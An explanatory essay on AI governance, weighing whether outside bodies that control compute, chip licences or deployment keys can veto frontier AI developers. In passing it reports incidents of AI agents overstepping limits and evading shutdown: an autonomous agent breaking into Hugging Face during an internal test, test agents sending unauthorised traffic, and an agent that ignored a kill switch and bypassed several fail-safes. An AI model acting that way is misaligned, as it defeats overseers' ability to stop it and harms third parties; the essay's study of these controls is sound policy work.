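# Can an independent body that controls compute or deployment keys check AI developers?

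## What an outside body with a veto is

At most of the large AI developers, as of late 2026, someone outside management's chain of command who thinks a new model is too dangerous to release cannot stop its release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026), which examines who controls the development of the most capable AI systems, found that outsiders can usually ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. Governments are a partial exception, as the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models showed.

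An oversight body with a veto is a group outside an AI developer's management chain that reviews the developer's decisions and can block them. It does this by withholding something the developer needs, which in most proposals is either computing power or the authorisation to put a model to use. It does not design models or choose customers.

### What a developer needs in order to go ahead

A model begins with a training run, in which specialised chips in data centres adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, over weeks or months until the model performs well. The computing power this takes is called compute. The finished weights are an ordinary file, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model.

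Deployment means putting a model to use, either externally, by giving customers access, or internally, within the company that built it. Companies increasingly use models internally to help build the next ones. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that there appeared to be no rules for internal deployment of highly advanced systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) still found only limited outside oversight of models that automate AI research. Public release exposes a model to public scrutiny, and companies often respond when problems become visible. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use doesn't create this pressure.

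A veto over release can miss incidents that begin before release. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, covers systems that a company offers to third parties, and incidents that happen outside structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But that breach began inside an internal test, with a model OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). On its face, the bill would not cover it.

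### Seeing, advising, publishing and stopping

In public debate, "oversight" tends to refer to several different powers. An outsider may be able to see what the developer is doing, advise it, publish their findings, or stop it.

An outside body can see what a developer is doing if it has access to the model before release, to staff, and to logs of what the model did. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators permanently inside AI companies, with roughly the access that internal risk teams have. Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security company XBOW, tests unreleased models for the major developers. He says in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese report that relays CNBC, that tests from the outside can show whether a model is capable of a dangerous task. An evaluator may also need the model's instructions, tools, permissions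 and activity logs to judge whether the whole system is dangerous.

A developer may accept or reject advice. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the usual cycle of testing, fixes and more testing, after which the developer decides whether to release the model. Ziegler says his team has no veto in that cycle. It can find a risk that the developer missed, so that the developer at least knows about the risk when deciding.

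Published findings reach customers, investors and legislators, so developers try to control what is published. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control in autumn 2026 over what evaluators could publish, because they were worried about their trade secrets. The companies dispute part of this. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, though it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text.

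None of this gives the evaluators power to stop a developer. Amodei cited bank supervision as his precedent, but Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar at the University of Wyoming, objected that bank examiners have powers well beyond working on site. They can order a bank to cease an activity, limit its growth, force out managers and, in extreme cases, close it. If the company picks the evaluators, limits what they see and may ignore their conclusions, Hill thinks the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department.

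An auditor compares what a company did with some standard and reports the result to others, often after the training run is over. A veto works before the act and does not depend on the company's agreement. The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 is closer to an audit, because it provides for internal and external auditors and, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes, is voluntary. Some companies, including OpenAI, have given a committee of their own the power to delay, though how far outside the management chain such a committee sits is a separate question.

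A law can also divide the powers among different bodies. Under a draft bill that Anthropic has promoted, an independent evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. The department takes the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who decides whether to halt the release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, no other federal department or official could order a halt. The evaluator, who sees a lot, therefore cannot stop a release, and the judge who can stop it sees only what the department brings.

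### The right to stop and the means to stop

An outside body can have legal authority (the right to order a halt) without physical control (the ability to bring one about even if the developer refuses), or the reverse.

A proposal in California would give state officials legal authority to shut down AI models that they might not be able to stop in practice. In November 2026, a report for Governor Gavin Newsom recommended letting officials order the immediate shutdown of a model that threatens imminent catastrophe. The order would take effect at once, while the courts reviewed it. The state has no such power today, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The report also acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*,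 so a model could keep running even if the courts upheld the order.

A body can also have the physical means to stop a developer without the right to use them, though real cases are harder to document than hypothetical ones. For example, technicians at a data centre that hosts a developer's chips might be able to cut the power immediately, even though the data centre company's contract requires it to keep the power on and no law gives it any say over what the chips compute.

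The AI Kill Switch Act, still in committee in late November 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, and would require developers to keep the technical ability to carry one out. Defying an emergency order could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day. The technical requirement matters because shutdown mechanisms can fail. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent failed to respond to a kill switch and bypassed several fail-safes before someone stopped it by hand.

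A stricter arrangement would build the need for permission into the computers themselves. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, describes a cryptographic "start switch" for large training runs. Several parties would share control of the switch, so none could start a run alone. The paper compares it to permissive action links, the code locks on nuclear weapons, and calls the idea speculative.

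### Why managers may not stop on their own

The managers of an AI company already have the right and, mostly, the means to stop developing or releasing a model, and sometimes they do. For example, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in spring 2026 because of cybersecurity risks. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, still sees the episode as a warning, because the public was relying on the discretion of a few executives.

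Competition presses on that discretion. Each company can slow itself down and none can slow the others, so a company that pauses alone may lose its place while the world becomes no safer. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, put a version of this into a small model. They have the military use of AI research in mind, but the structure carries over. Each institution chooses a level of restraint r between 0 and 1 while its competitors show an average restraint r̄, and its payoff is

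U = β(1 − r)r̄ + γr − κr²

The first term is what an institution gains by being laxer than restrained rivals, the second is the reputational reward for restraint, and the third is restraint's cost. With the paper's default values (β = 0.8, γ = 0.3, κ = 0.6), an institution does best by choosing r = (0.3 − 0.8r̄)/1.2. All institutions can do this at once only if each chooses r = 0.15. If they could all bind themselves to a common level, each would get the highest payoff at about r = 0.39. Each institution therefore ends up less restrained than it would want the whole group, itself included, to be.

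The coefficients are illustrative, so the exact figures don't matter. We also can't conclude from the model that a veto would solve the problem, because Sahoo and colleagues set restraint under a veto equal to whatever level the veto enforces. The hard question is what level a real body would enforce, given its own budget and concerns.

Like competition, money already committed gives a developer a reason not to halt a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by *The Information* that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it extending years ahead. Unlike money already spent, which should not affect the next decision, commitments that fall due over years require future revenue, and a manager who halts a release also halts revenue.

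If managers cannot be relied on, an outside body needs control over something developers need, and Heim and colleagues give four reasons why compute is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can refuse them to a particular buyer, whereas data, algorithms and weights are easy to copy. Chip use can be measured, and very few firms can make the chips. Heim and colleagues also warn that controlling compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve and developers need less of it for a given capability. They expect central control over compute to tempt the officials or companies that have it to misuse it.

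Release is the other natural point of control. Before release, the developer holds the only authorised copy of the model and can still change its mind. If it publishes the weights, no later order can bring them back. Even if customers can only reach the model through the company's own servers, release is when any harm can spread outside the company. However, internal deployment comes earlier, so a body that checks only public releases will miss it.

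### Rosenbacke and colleagues on control

*Who Can Say No?* starts from the claim that people give away control of AI one delegation at a time, in organisations where nobody is in a position to refuse. Its short definition of control requires a person who can notice that something is seriously wrong, contest the decision, halt the system, and reverse what has been done, and who stands to lose something if they fail to act. The longer definition refers to identifiable people and institutions, and replaces the ability to reverse with the ability to intervene in time to alter the outcome. This change is sensible because some decisions cannot be reversed, so control over them has to be exercised beforehand.

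The paper asks developers to state publicly who inside the company can say no, who outside it can, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. A proper answer must contain a named decision owner, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or has tested under independent observation, or else an honest admission that neither has happened. The paper calls an untested stop "a claim, not a fact". I think this demanding standard is the right one to borrow, though the paper itself acknowledges that the number of stops is a poor score, since frequent stops may mean a vigilant supervisor or sloppy work upstream. The number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more telling.

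The paper proposes two new bodies. The first is a supervisor, a team inside each laboratory that has the same access as employees but is paid from a pooled fund. It can halt the actions on a short published list, which would cover starting a training run above a stated amount of compute, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. The second is a panel of five to seven named members that reads the developers' answers and publishes which of them meet the standard. No laboratory or fund being judged gets a seat, and no contributor may supply more than 20 percent of the money. The panel does not inspect weights or certify models, and can only publish. The paper compares it to Sweden's Council on Legislation, whose judges give a public opinion on bills that parliament may then pass anyway.

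The division of powers between the supervisor and the publishing panel is not clean. Elsewhere in the paper, the supervisor may impose a short emergency stop that "only the independent body can extend", which would give the panel a veto too. Neither body exists. The supervisor's power would rest at first on a contract, and the paper acknowledges that a developer facing a costly stop could withdraw from it or move the work abroad. The paper also discloses that three of its four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review. It describes its fifty historical precedents, from football referees to bank examiners, as illustrations, and they do not show that the design would work for AI.

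### A test in five parts

Drawing on theories of regulation and accountability, the paper lists four conditions for such a body: authority, information, independence and accountability. Time constrains all four. A body that lacks any of these can let a dangerous model through (a false approval) or block a safe one (a false refusal). False refusals also harm people, though less visibly. For example, patients may wait longer for a treatment, or a small developer may run out of money. The four conditions and the time constraint give five questions to ask about a particular body.

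1. Independence: who appoints the members, who pays them, and who can dismiss them? The developer is the obvious threat, but a minister or a rival company with a hand on the budget would do as well.

2. Information: what can the body see without asking the developer's permission? It needs to know about internal deployment as well as planned releases, and it needs people able to understand what they are looking at.

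3. Power to stop: can the body halt a training run or a deployment against the developer's wishes, by right and in practice? Has anyone used or tested that power?

4. Speed: can the body learn of a problem, decide and act before the harm is done? OpenAI's engineers saw some of their test agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 and grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. They worked inside the company. An outside body would have started further back.

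5. Accountability: who reviews the body's own decisions, including its decisions to do nothing? Rosenbacke and colleagues would require a fast right of appeal, published reasons for every override, and a record of each occasion on which the supervisor could have acted and did not. Whoever reads that record is another overseer, with interests of their own, and the authors do not claim that the chain has an end.

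## Controlling a developer's compute

A developer needs compute at every stage, from the first experiments on a model to answering customers' questions. A body that controls the supply can therefore act before a dangerous model exists, and it can also check internal use, which a check on public releases misses. It could act when a manufacturer sells the chips, when a data centre rents them out, when a company divides them among its teams, or each time a chip starts work.

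### Why a body can withhold compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for compute as a point of control. It relies on the four reasons already given: chips are hard to hide in large numbers, easy to withhold and easy to measure, and very few firms make them.

Few buildings can host a large training run. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2023 the world had only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts. Whoever holds a chip can also stop others from using it by disconnecting its network or power. Nobody can block access to a published algorithm in this way, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s. Because chips have known speeds, an inspector who can count them can calculate the most computation their owner could have done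 in a month.

A single company dominates each of several stages of the supply chain. In 2020 TSMC of Taiwan had about 90 percent of the contract market for advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, the kind most AI developers use.

The paper also explains why a government shouldn't wait until a model is finished to regulate it. One copy of a model runs on relatively few chips, so inspectors can't expect to find every copy, especially after a theft. A model can also do great harm even if few people use it. If it helps one person design a pathogen, the design can be used far from the computer that produced it.

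Much of this still holds at the end of 2026, though more for large clusters than for chips in transit. In 2026, US prosecutors charged senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers into China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). At an assumed $40,000 a chip, servers included, that is about 60,000 chips, enough for a very large training run if one buyer could gather them all. Control over the supply chain is also weakening in China, where Beijing has banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres to help its own manufacturers. Chipmaking machines look like a more reliable bottleneck. A bill before Congress, the Match Act, would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict what ASML and Tokyo Electron sell to China.

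### Selling chips on condition

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes rewarding companies that accept oversight with access to the best chips. A company planning a frontier training run would first have to notify its government. Later it would also have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might need approval before starting. Data centres would report how customers use their chips, and inspectors would check those reports against what they found on site. Governments would prevent companies that refused these terms from accumulating enough chips for a frontier training run.

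The same bargain would apply between countries. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, would check each country's rules, and countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. Belfield notes that the supply chain for AI chips is even more concentrated than the one for nuclear material, which should make chips easier to control. Each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear export list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. He expects the institutions to take years or decades to build.

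Under this scheme, a government or an international agency decides whether to allow a chip sale, and chip sellers and customs officers enforce the decision. A refusal stops the next delivery but doesn't affect chips already in place, which can keep working for years. Control over sales is therefore useful against a newcomer, or against a developer whose next model needs a much bigger cluster, but nearly useless in an emergency.

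Governments already license chip sales, but for purposes other than checking AI developers. Since January 2026 the US has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) lists what applicants must certify, including that the sale will not materially delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American users. Those conditions protect other buyers and don't cover how the customer handles dangerous models. A November 2026 rule added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it exempts recipients headquartered in the US if the supplier files monthly reports. A developer in California can buy chips without accepting any of the oversight that Belfield has in mind.

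Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies in the region must register with Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's system for tracking chips, to get official partner status and the preferred access to chips that comes with it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced a wider duty for "neoclouds" outside the US, firms that specialise in renting out AI chips. A seller of scarce chips can therefore make inspection a condition of access to them. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia has named no penalties, so it is less clear what happens to a customer who fails the inspection.

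### The cloud provider as gatekeeper

Many developers rent chips from cloud providers, which can see the size of the cluster, the hours used and the bill, and can switch the service off. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the law make use of this position. It compares cloud providers to banks, which must identify customers, keep records and block certain payments. A cloud provider would secure its customers' models against theft, keep records of large users, verify what those users declare and, in some cases, refuse service to a developer without a licence.

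To verify how a customer uses its chips, the provider would first ask for the customer's identity and a statement of what the chips are for, then compare that statement with technical traces. In 2024 a frontier training run typically kept tens of thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with heavy traffic among them and little to the outside world. Serving a model to customers produces a different pattern. Software can learn to recognise such patterns. On a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, classifiers distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data centre, and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

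A customer can also try to avoid the reporting limit by splitting one training run among several providers, so that no single provider sees a total above the limit. The paper proposes that providers record the rate at which a customer can compute as well as the total. Somebody who rents 40,000 chips for nine days uses little compute compared with a long training run, but the high rate would show up in the records. This works only if someone collects the records from all the providers.

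A provider controls the network, so it could cut off a customer within minutes of receiving an order, but the order itself may take much longer. The gatekeeping role described in the paper built on a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Little replaced it in US law until 19 November 2026, when a new rule on remote access to chips took effect.

The rule closes a gap in the export controls, which had let Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips rent them in other countries. Now a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that will provide large amounts of compute to companies based in China, Macau, Russia or one of about twenty other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US measure of chip power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips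 Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. This limit is low, since 750 H100s at typical efficiency would take about twelve years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the 2023 order required a report.

The rule also covers chips already in place, which sales controls cannot do. A foreign data centre needs permission to start renting its chips to one of the listed companies above the limit. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that centres already providing such access have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. That is about as long as the example training run in *Governing Through the Cloud*.

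This rule is the closest thing in force to an outside veto over rented compute. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security makes the decisions, and suppliers and data centres must carry them out. However, the test is where the customer has its headquarters, so a reckless developer from a friendly country passes. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. The bureau used to advise that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and it had backed a bill that would have given it this authority but never passed. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it is unclear whether the bureau can impose everything in the rule without that bill.

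### Dividing compute inside a company

A company can also control compute by deciding which of its own teams gets it. OpenAI made the best-known promise about this in July 2023. It set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI said that over the next four years, this work would get 20 percent of the compute the company had already secured.

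Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. About half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team told *Fortune* that month that it never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike's complaint is consistent with their account.

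The promise would have been hard to enforce even with goodwill. It covered 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, a fixed amount that becomes a smaller share of the total as the company adds compute. If the total tripled every year, that amount would be only about 2 percent of it two years later. OpenAI published no measurements of compute use that an outsider could check against the promise, and nobody outside management could order the company to reallocate its chips.

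A safety budget for compute is technically the fastest of the controls, since the software that schedules jobs on a cluster can move chips from one team to another the same day. Many AI companies must divide chips among teams anyway, because they never have enough. But managers both set the budget and enforce it, so the arrangement is not independent unless outsiders gain a binding say over the budget, for instance through a stakeholder vote. The budget can supply the compute for the tests that a body needs to judge a model, but unlike a veto, it leaves the developer free to train the next model with the remaining 80 percent.

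### A licence that the chip checks

The controls described so far depend on a person or company obeying an order. With a licence built into the chip, the hardware would carry out the order. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version of this called offline licensing.

1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity number and stores in it the body's public key, a number that can confirm the body's digital signature but cannot produce one.
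2. The developer asks the body for a licence covering particular chips.
3. The body signs a short message that names the chip and states how much it may compute.
4. The chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, checks the signature and starts a counter.
5. When the counter runs out, the chip stops working until it receives a new licence.

The chip needs no internet connection, hence "offline". It does need protected memory for the counter and a way to stop someone reinstalling old firmware that lacks the check. Based on public documents, Petrie thought that Nvidia's H100 already had the necessary features and that manufacturers could add licensing to existing chips within about a year. He acknowledged that someone with physical access to the chip could attack it directly. The defence is largely economic, because a thief might open one chip with expensive equipment but would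 find it much harder to repeat the attack on thousands.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) developed a more ambitious design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. A separate processor beside the AI chip, in a tamper-resistant enclosure, would monitor what the chip does. A simple licence can only allow or block all work, but this processor could enforce rules about the computation itself, such as a limit on the size of a training run. The parties could inspect the processor's design and agree on new rules later. This approach would need new hardware, so it would not cover the chips in today's data centres.

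With either design, whoever holds the signing key decides whether to license a chip, and the chip enforces that decision. A thief who stole the key could license any chip, and a single keyholder could shut down a developer without anyone else's agreement, so some proposals split the key among several holders.

No US law requires chips to check a licence. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was preparing to pass as part of the annual defence bill in early December 2026, concerns only chips' location. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites unnamed sources who said that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include it. The act would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify that exported chips have not gone to forbidden places. On-site audits would satisfy the text that a House committee passed in March. Rehman, who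 claims no legal expertise, fairly objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the text specifies "periodic" audits, which a smuggler could anticipate. The verification system would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip.

Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor and former physicist, wants to go further. He told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, and he now says he will introduce a licensing bill in 2027. That bill would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

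Whether the industry can do even the simpler tracking is disputed. The chipmakers' trade association called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says that Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately, but never in writing, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia's later conduct supports his claim about tracking. Its Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 chips and can confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine on the two newest generations. But the software only reads data from the chips, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains, so its use on this scale does not show that a licence able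 to stop a chip would withstand an owner determined to bypass it.

### A licence worked through

Suppose such chips exist, and a body licenses a developer to use 40,000 H100s for 90 days, or 2,160 hours, with a cap of 10²⁶ operations. The number of operations a cluster performs is

operations = chips × top speed × utilisation × seconds

An H100 has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the developer gets only a share of that speed, called utilisation. Heim and colleagues assume 34 percent. At that rate the cluster reaches the cap on about day 85, so the licence is just long enough for one run of this size.

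Their paper gives a higher figure of around 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. By the formula above, that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. A body that based licences on the paper's figure, without capping operations, would permit about 60% more computing than it intended.

Limiting chips and hours only loosely limits the amount of computation. At full speed, the 40,000 chips could perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, three times the cap. No developer gets full speed, but one whose engineers raise utilisation from 34 to 50 percent would reach the cap on day 58. To enforce the cap, each chip would count its operations and stop at its share, 2.5 × 10²¹. Within the cap, the developer could train one large model or dozens of small ones, or serve customers.

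When the licence expires, the chips stop taking work. Training teams save their progress regularly, so an interrupted run loses some hours of work and can resume if the body renews the licence. The saved weights stay on the developer's disks. If the licence expires after the run has finished, the developer already has the model and can run copies on a modest number of chips that the licence never covered.

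The length of the licence also determines how long a cut-off can take. If the body licenses all 90 days at once and sees something alarming on day 20, it may have to wait 70 days for the chips to stop. With weekly licences, it waits a week at most, but the developer then depends on the body to renew on time every week for three months. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, a missed renewal leaves the developer paying over $13 million for a week of idle chips. A body that does nothing stops all work, safe or dangerous, under short licences and lets it all continue under long ones.

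The body learns from this which chips the developer is using, how many, and when the developer requests a renewal. An early request means the developer has used the chips more than expected. The body does not learn whether the developer has a model or what that model can do.

### Owners and suppliers with their own interests

Some developers, including Google and Meta, own their data centres, so their compute provider is part of the same company. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company that supplies its own compute, so that it couldn't avoid them by calling the use internal. That closes a legal gap, but the company would still have to report on itself and cut off its own access. An outside body would need its own inspectors or meters in the data centre, or chips that check for a licence. Controlling chip sales still works to some extent, since even a company that designs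 its own chips usually needs another firm to manufacture them.

Renting doesn't guarantee an arm's-length relationship either. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, and all three have also sold these developers computing power. A provider that cuts off such a customer loses revenue and damages its own investment, so it has reasons to overlook problems. Google also competes with Anthropic, so it may be tempted to find a safety reason for slowing Anthropic down. Heim and colleagues expect their proposal to have little effect on competition because it concerns only a few very large customers. That addresses the worry about paperwork for small firms, but not the conflict of interest when a provider gains or loses from its own decision.

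The *Financial Times* reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had told cloud companies to keep Chinese customers below half of their business on new contracts. Five people described the instruction, which Nvidia's sales staff gave orally. Nvidia has not confirmed it. If the report is right, a private supplier limited other firms' access to compute worldwide, and those firms had no document to challenge and nobody to appeal to.

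Separating the decision from its execution removes most of the compute supplier's discretion over orders. The outside body decides and publishes each order, and the supplier must carry it out for friends and rivals alike. But the supplier still controls much of the evidence, because the body will often learn of suspicious use from the supplier.

### Getting more from less compute

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer chips. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Applied to the licence above, the estimate implies that a model that takes 40,000 chips today would take about 5,000 in two years. Across the plausible range, it would take about 1,400 to 12,000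 chips, and a limit set at a fixed number of operations would miss the run even at the high end.

The body can lower the limit, but then it must license many more companies, most of them harmless, and hidden clusters become harder to find. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less useful if algorithms improved enough, or if developers learned to train large models across many scattered sites.

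One decent reply is that efficiency also helps the companies with the most compute go further, as Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in 2023. Those companies will usually reach a dangerous capability first, so a body that watches the largest runs gets a warning and some time to prepare before smaller developers catch up. Another decent reply is that the average may exaggerate what small developers gain. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that much of the measured improvement depends on scale, and that progress for small models had been far slower than people assumed. If that holds, an evader with 1,400 chips is worse off than the simple halving suggests.

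Both estimates stop at 2023, before developers began spending heavily on training models to reason at length. Neither reply covers a narrow model, such as one built for biology, that is dangerous without needing much compute. Sastry and colleagues accept that such models need other controls. Compute limits are best regarded as a way to delay the spread of a capability, and nobody can say precisely how long the delay will last.

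### When research and customers share the chips

The chips that train the next model can also serve the current one, so a developer that faces a limit on new training chips can move existing chips from serving customers to training overnight. A body that cuts off the whole cluster stops the training, but it also stops the customers' service, including for any hospital or power company that relies on it. The threat to cut off the cluster becomes less believable as that harm grows, so a body with no narrower option may let a dangerous run continue.

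One answer is to physically limit how fast chips can exchange data, an approach Sastry and colleagues discuss. This would hamper large training runs much more than ordinary use. Another is to license compute by purpose. The November rule already does this in one case, by exempting systems used only to recommend products or content. The rule relies on the supplier to report the arrangement, and recommending products is unusually easy to distinguish from building a frontier model.

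Training and use are getting harder to tell apart. Reinforcement learning is now a large part of how developers improve their models. The model attempts tasks repeatedly, and the developer adjusts its weights according to the results. Most of that computing consists of running the model, so on a meter it can look the same as heavy customer use. Internal research agents raise the same difficulty, because a company that uses a model to design its successor is using its chips only to run a model. A body that wants to stop one model and leave the others working needs control over that model's weights or over permission to use it.

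## Controlling release through permits and cryptographic keys

An outside body can control a single model through a deployment key, an authorisation the developer needs before it can release or run the model. The key can be a legal permit, a contractual right of approval or a cryptographic secret.

### Permits, contracts and secrets

Where the law requires a permit, releasing a model without one is an offence. China comes closest to requiring one. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a company to complete a security assessment and register before offering the public a service that could sway opinion. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can launch a general-purpose model without permission, though the European Commission can later require it to restrict or withdraw the model. The US bills already described would let officials or a judge halt a model, but developers wouldn't need permission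 before every release.

A developer can agree by contract to let another party approve its releases, perhaps in exchange for money or compute. Microsoft and OpenAI made such an agreement when they set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most capable models before release. Microsoft profits from those models, so it is hardly a disinterested check. If a developer releases a model without the required approval, the other party can sue, but customers may use the model for months before a court rules.

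The third form relies on encryption, which scrambles the weights so that nobody can use them without a secret key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version called model locking as one way to pause AI development. The chips would encrypt the weights, and an oversight body, or several parties together, would hold the key. The developer could train and test the model without the key but would need it to deploy. No frontier developer is known to work this way. Developers may encrypt their weights to protect them from theft, but they hold the keys themselves.

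A permit or contract gives the body the right to stop a release, and a cryptographic key gives it the means. A body with only the key could misuse it, for example by refusing to unlock a model that the law allows.

### A model's path through a permit process

Suppose a developer applies to offer a finished model to customers through its own servers. It submits its test results, a description of its safeguards and a hash of the weights, which is a short number calculated from the whole file. Changing a single weight changes the hash completely. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes hardware that itself calculates and signs the hash, so that an outsider can later check which model ran.

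Developers update their models often, and every update produces a new hash. The body must either review each update or say which changes need no review. Exempting changes is risky, because a small amount of further training can remove a model's safeguards.

The body then runs its own tests. The developer doesn't want to hand over its weights, and the body doesn't want to reveal its questions, since the developer could train the model to pass them. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software, tried out a solution with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. They used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only the evaluation code that both sides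 had approved. The trial used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and public biology questions, so it tested the procedure but not the harder task of protecting a frontier model's weights.

The body then approves the model, refuses it or sets conditions. It might approve the model for six months, for a thousand vetted companies, on servers in two named data centres, with a filter on questions about pathogens. The conditions matter as much as the approval, because the body can learn little about the product customers will use by testing the model without its filters.

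During those six months, the body can compare signed hashes from the two data centres with the hash it approved. Issuing a fresh hardware certificate for every answer would be too slow, so *Trusted Model Environment* suggests issuing one for a whole batch, or having the hardware certify a signing key once and using that key for later answers. The certificates prove which model ran, but they don't show whether a customer used the answers to break into a bank, so the body also needs incident reports and access to activity logs.

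If the reports are bad enough, the body withdraws the permit and the developer must stop the service. As a backstop, Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers check for a model's licence before hosting it and disable harmful models. To stop a developer that runs its own data centres, the body would need a court, inspectors or a cryptographic key.

### Approval first or recall later

A body that can only recall models lets every release go ahead and intervenes when something goes wrong. This avoids delaying safe models, but some harm happens before the body acts. For illustration, suppose that reviewing a model before release delays it by four weeks, at a cost of $50 million a week to the developer and its customers. Each review then costs $200 million. If one model in fifty is dangerous and the tests catch half of those, one review in a hundred stops a dangerous model. Reviewing every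 model is worthwhile only if such a model would otherwise do more than $20 billion of harm before it was recalled. Mistakenly refusing safe models would raise that figure.

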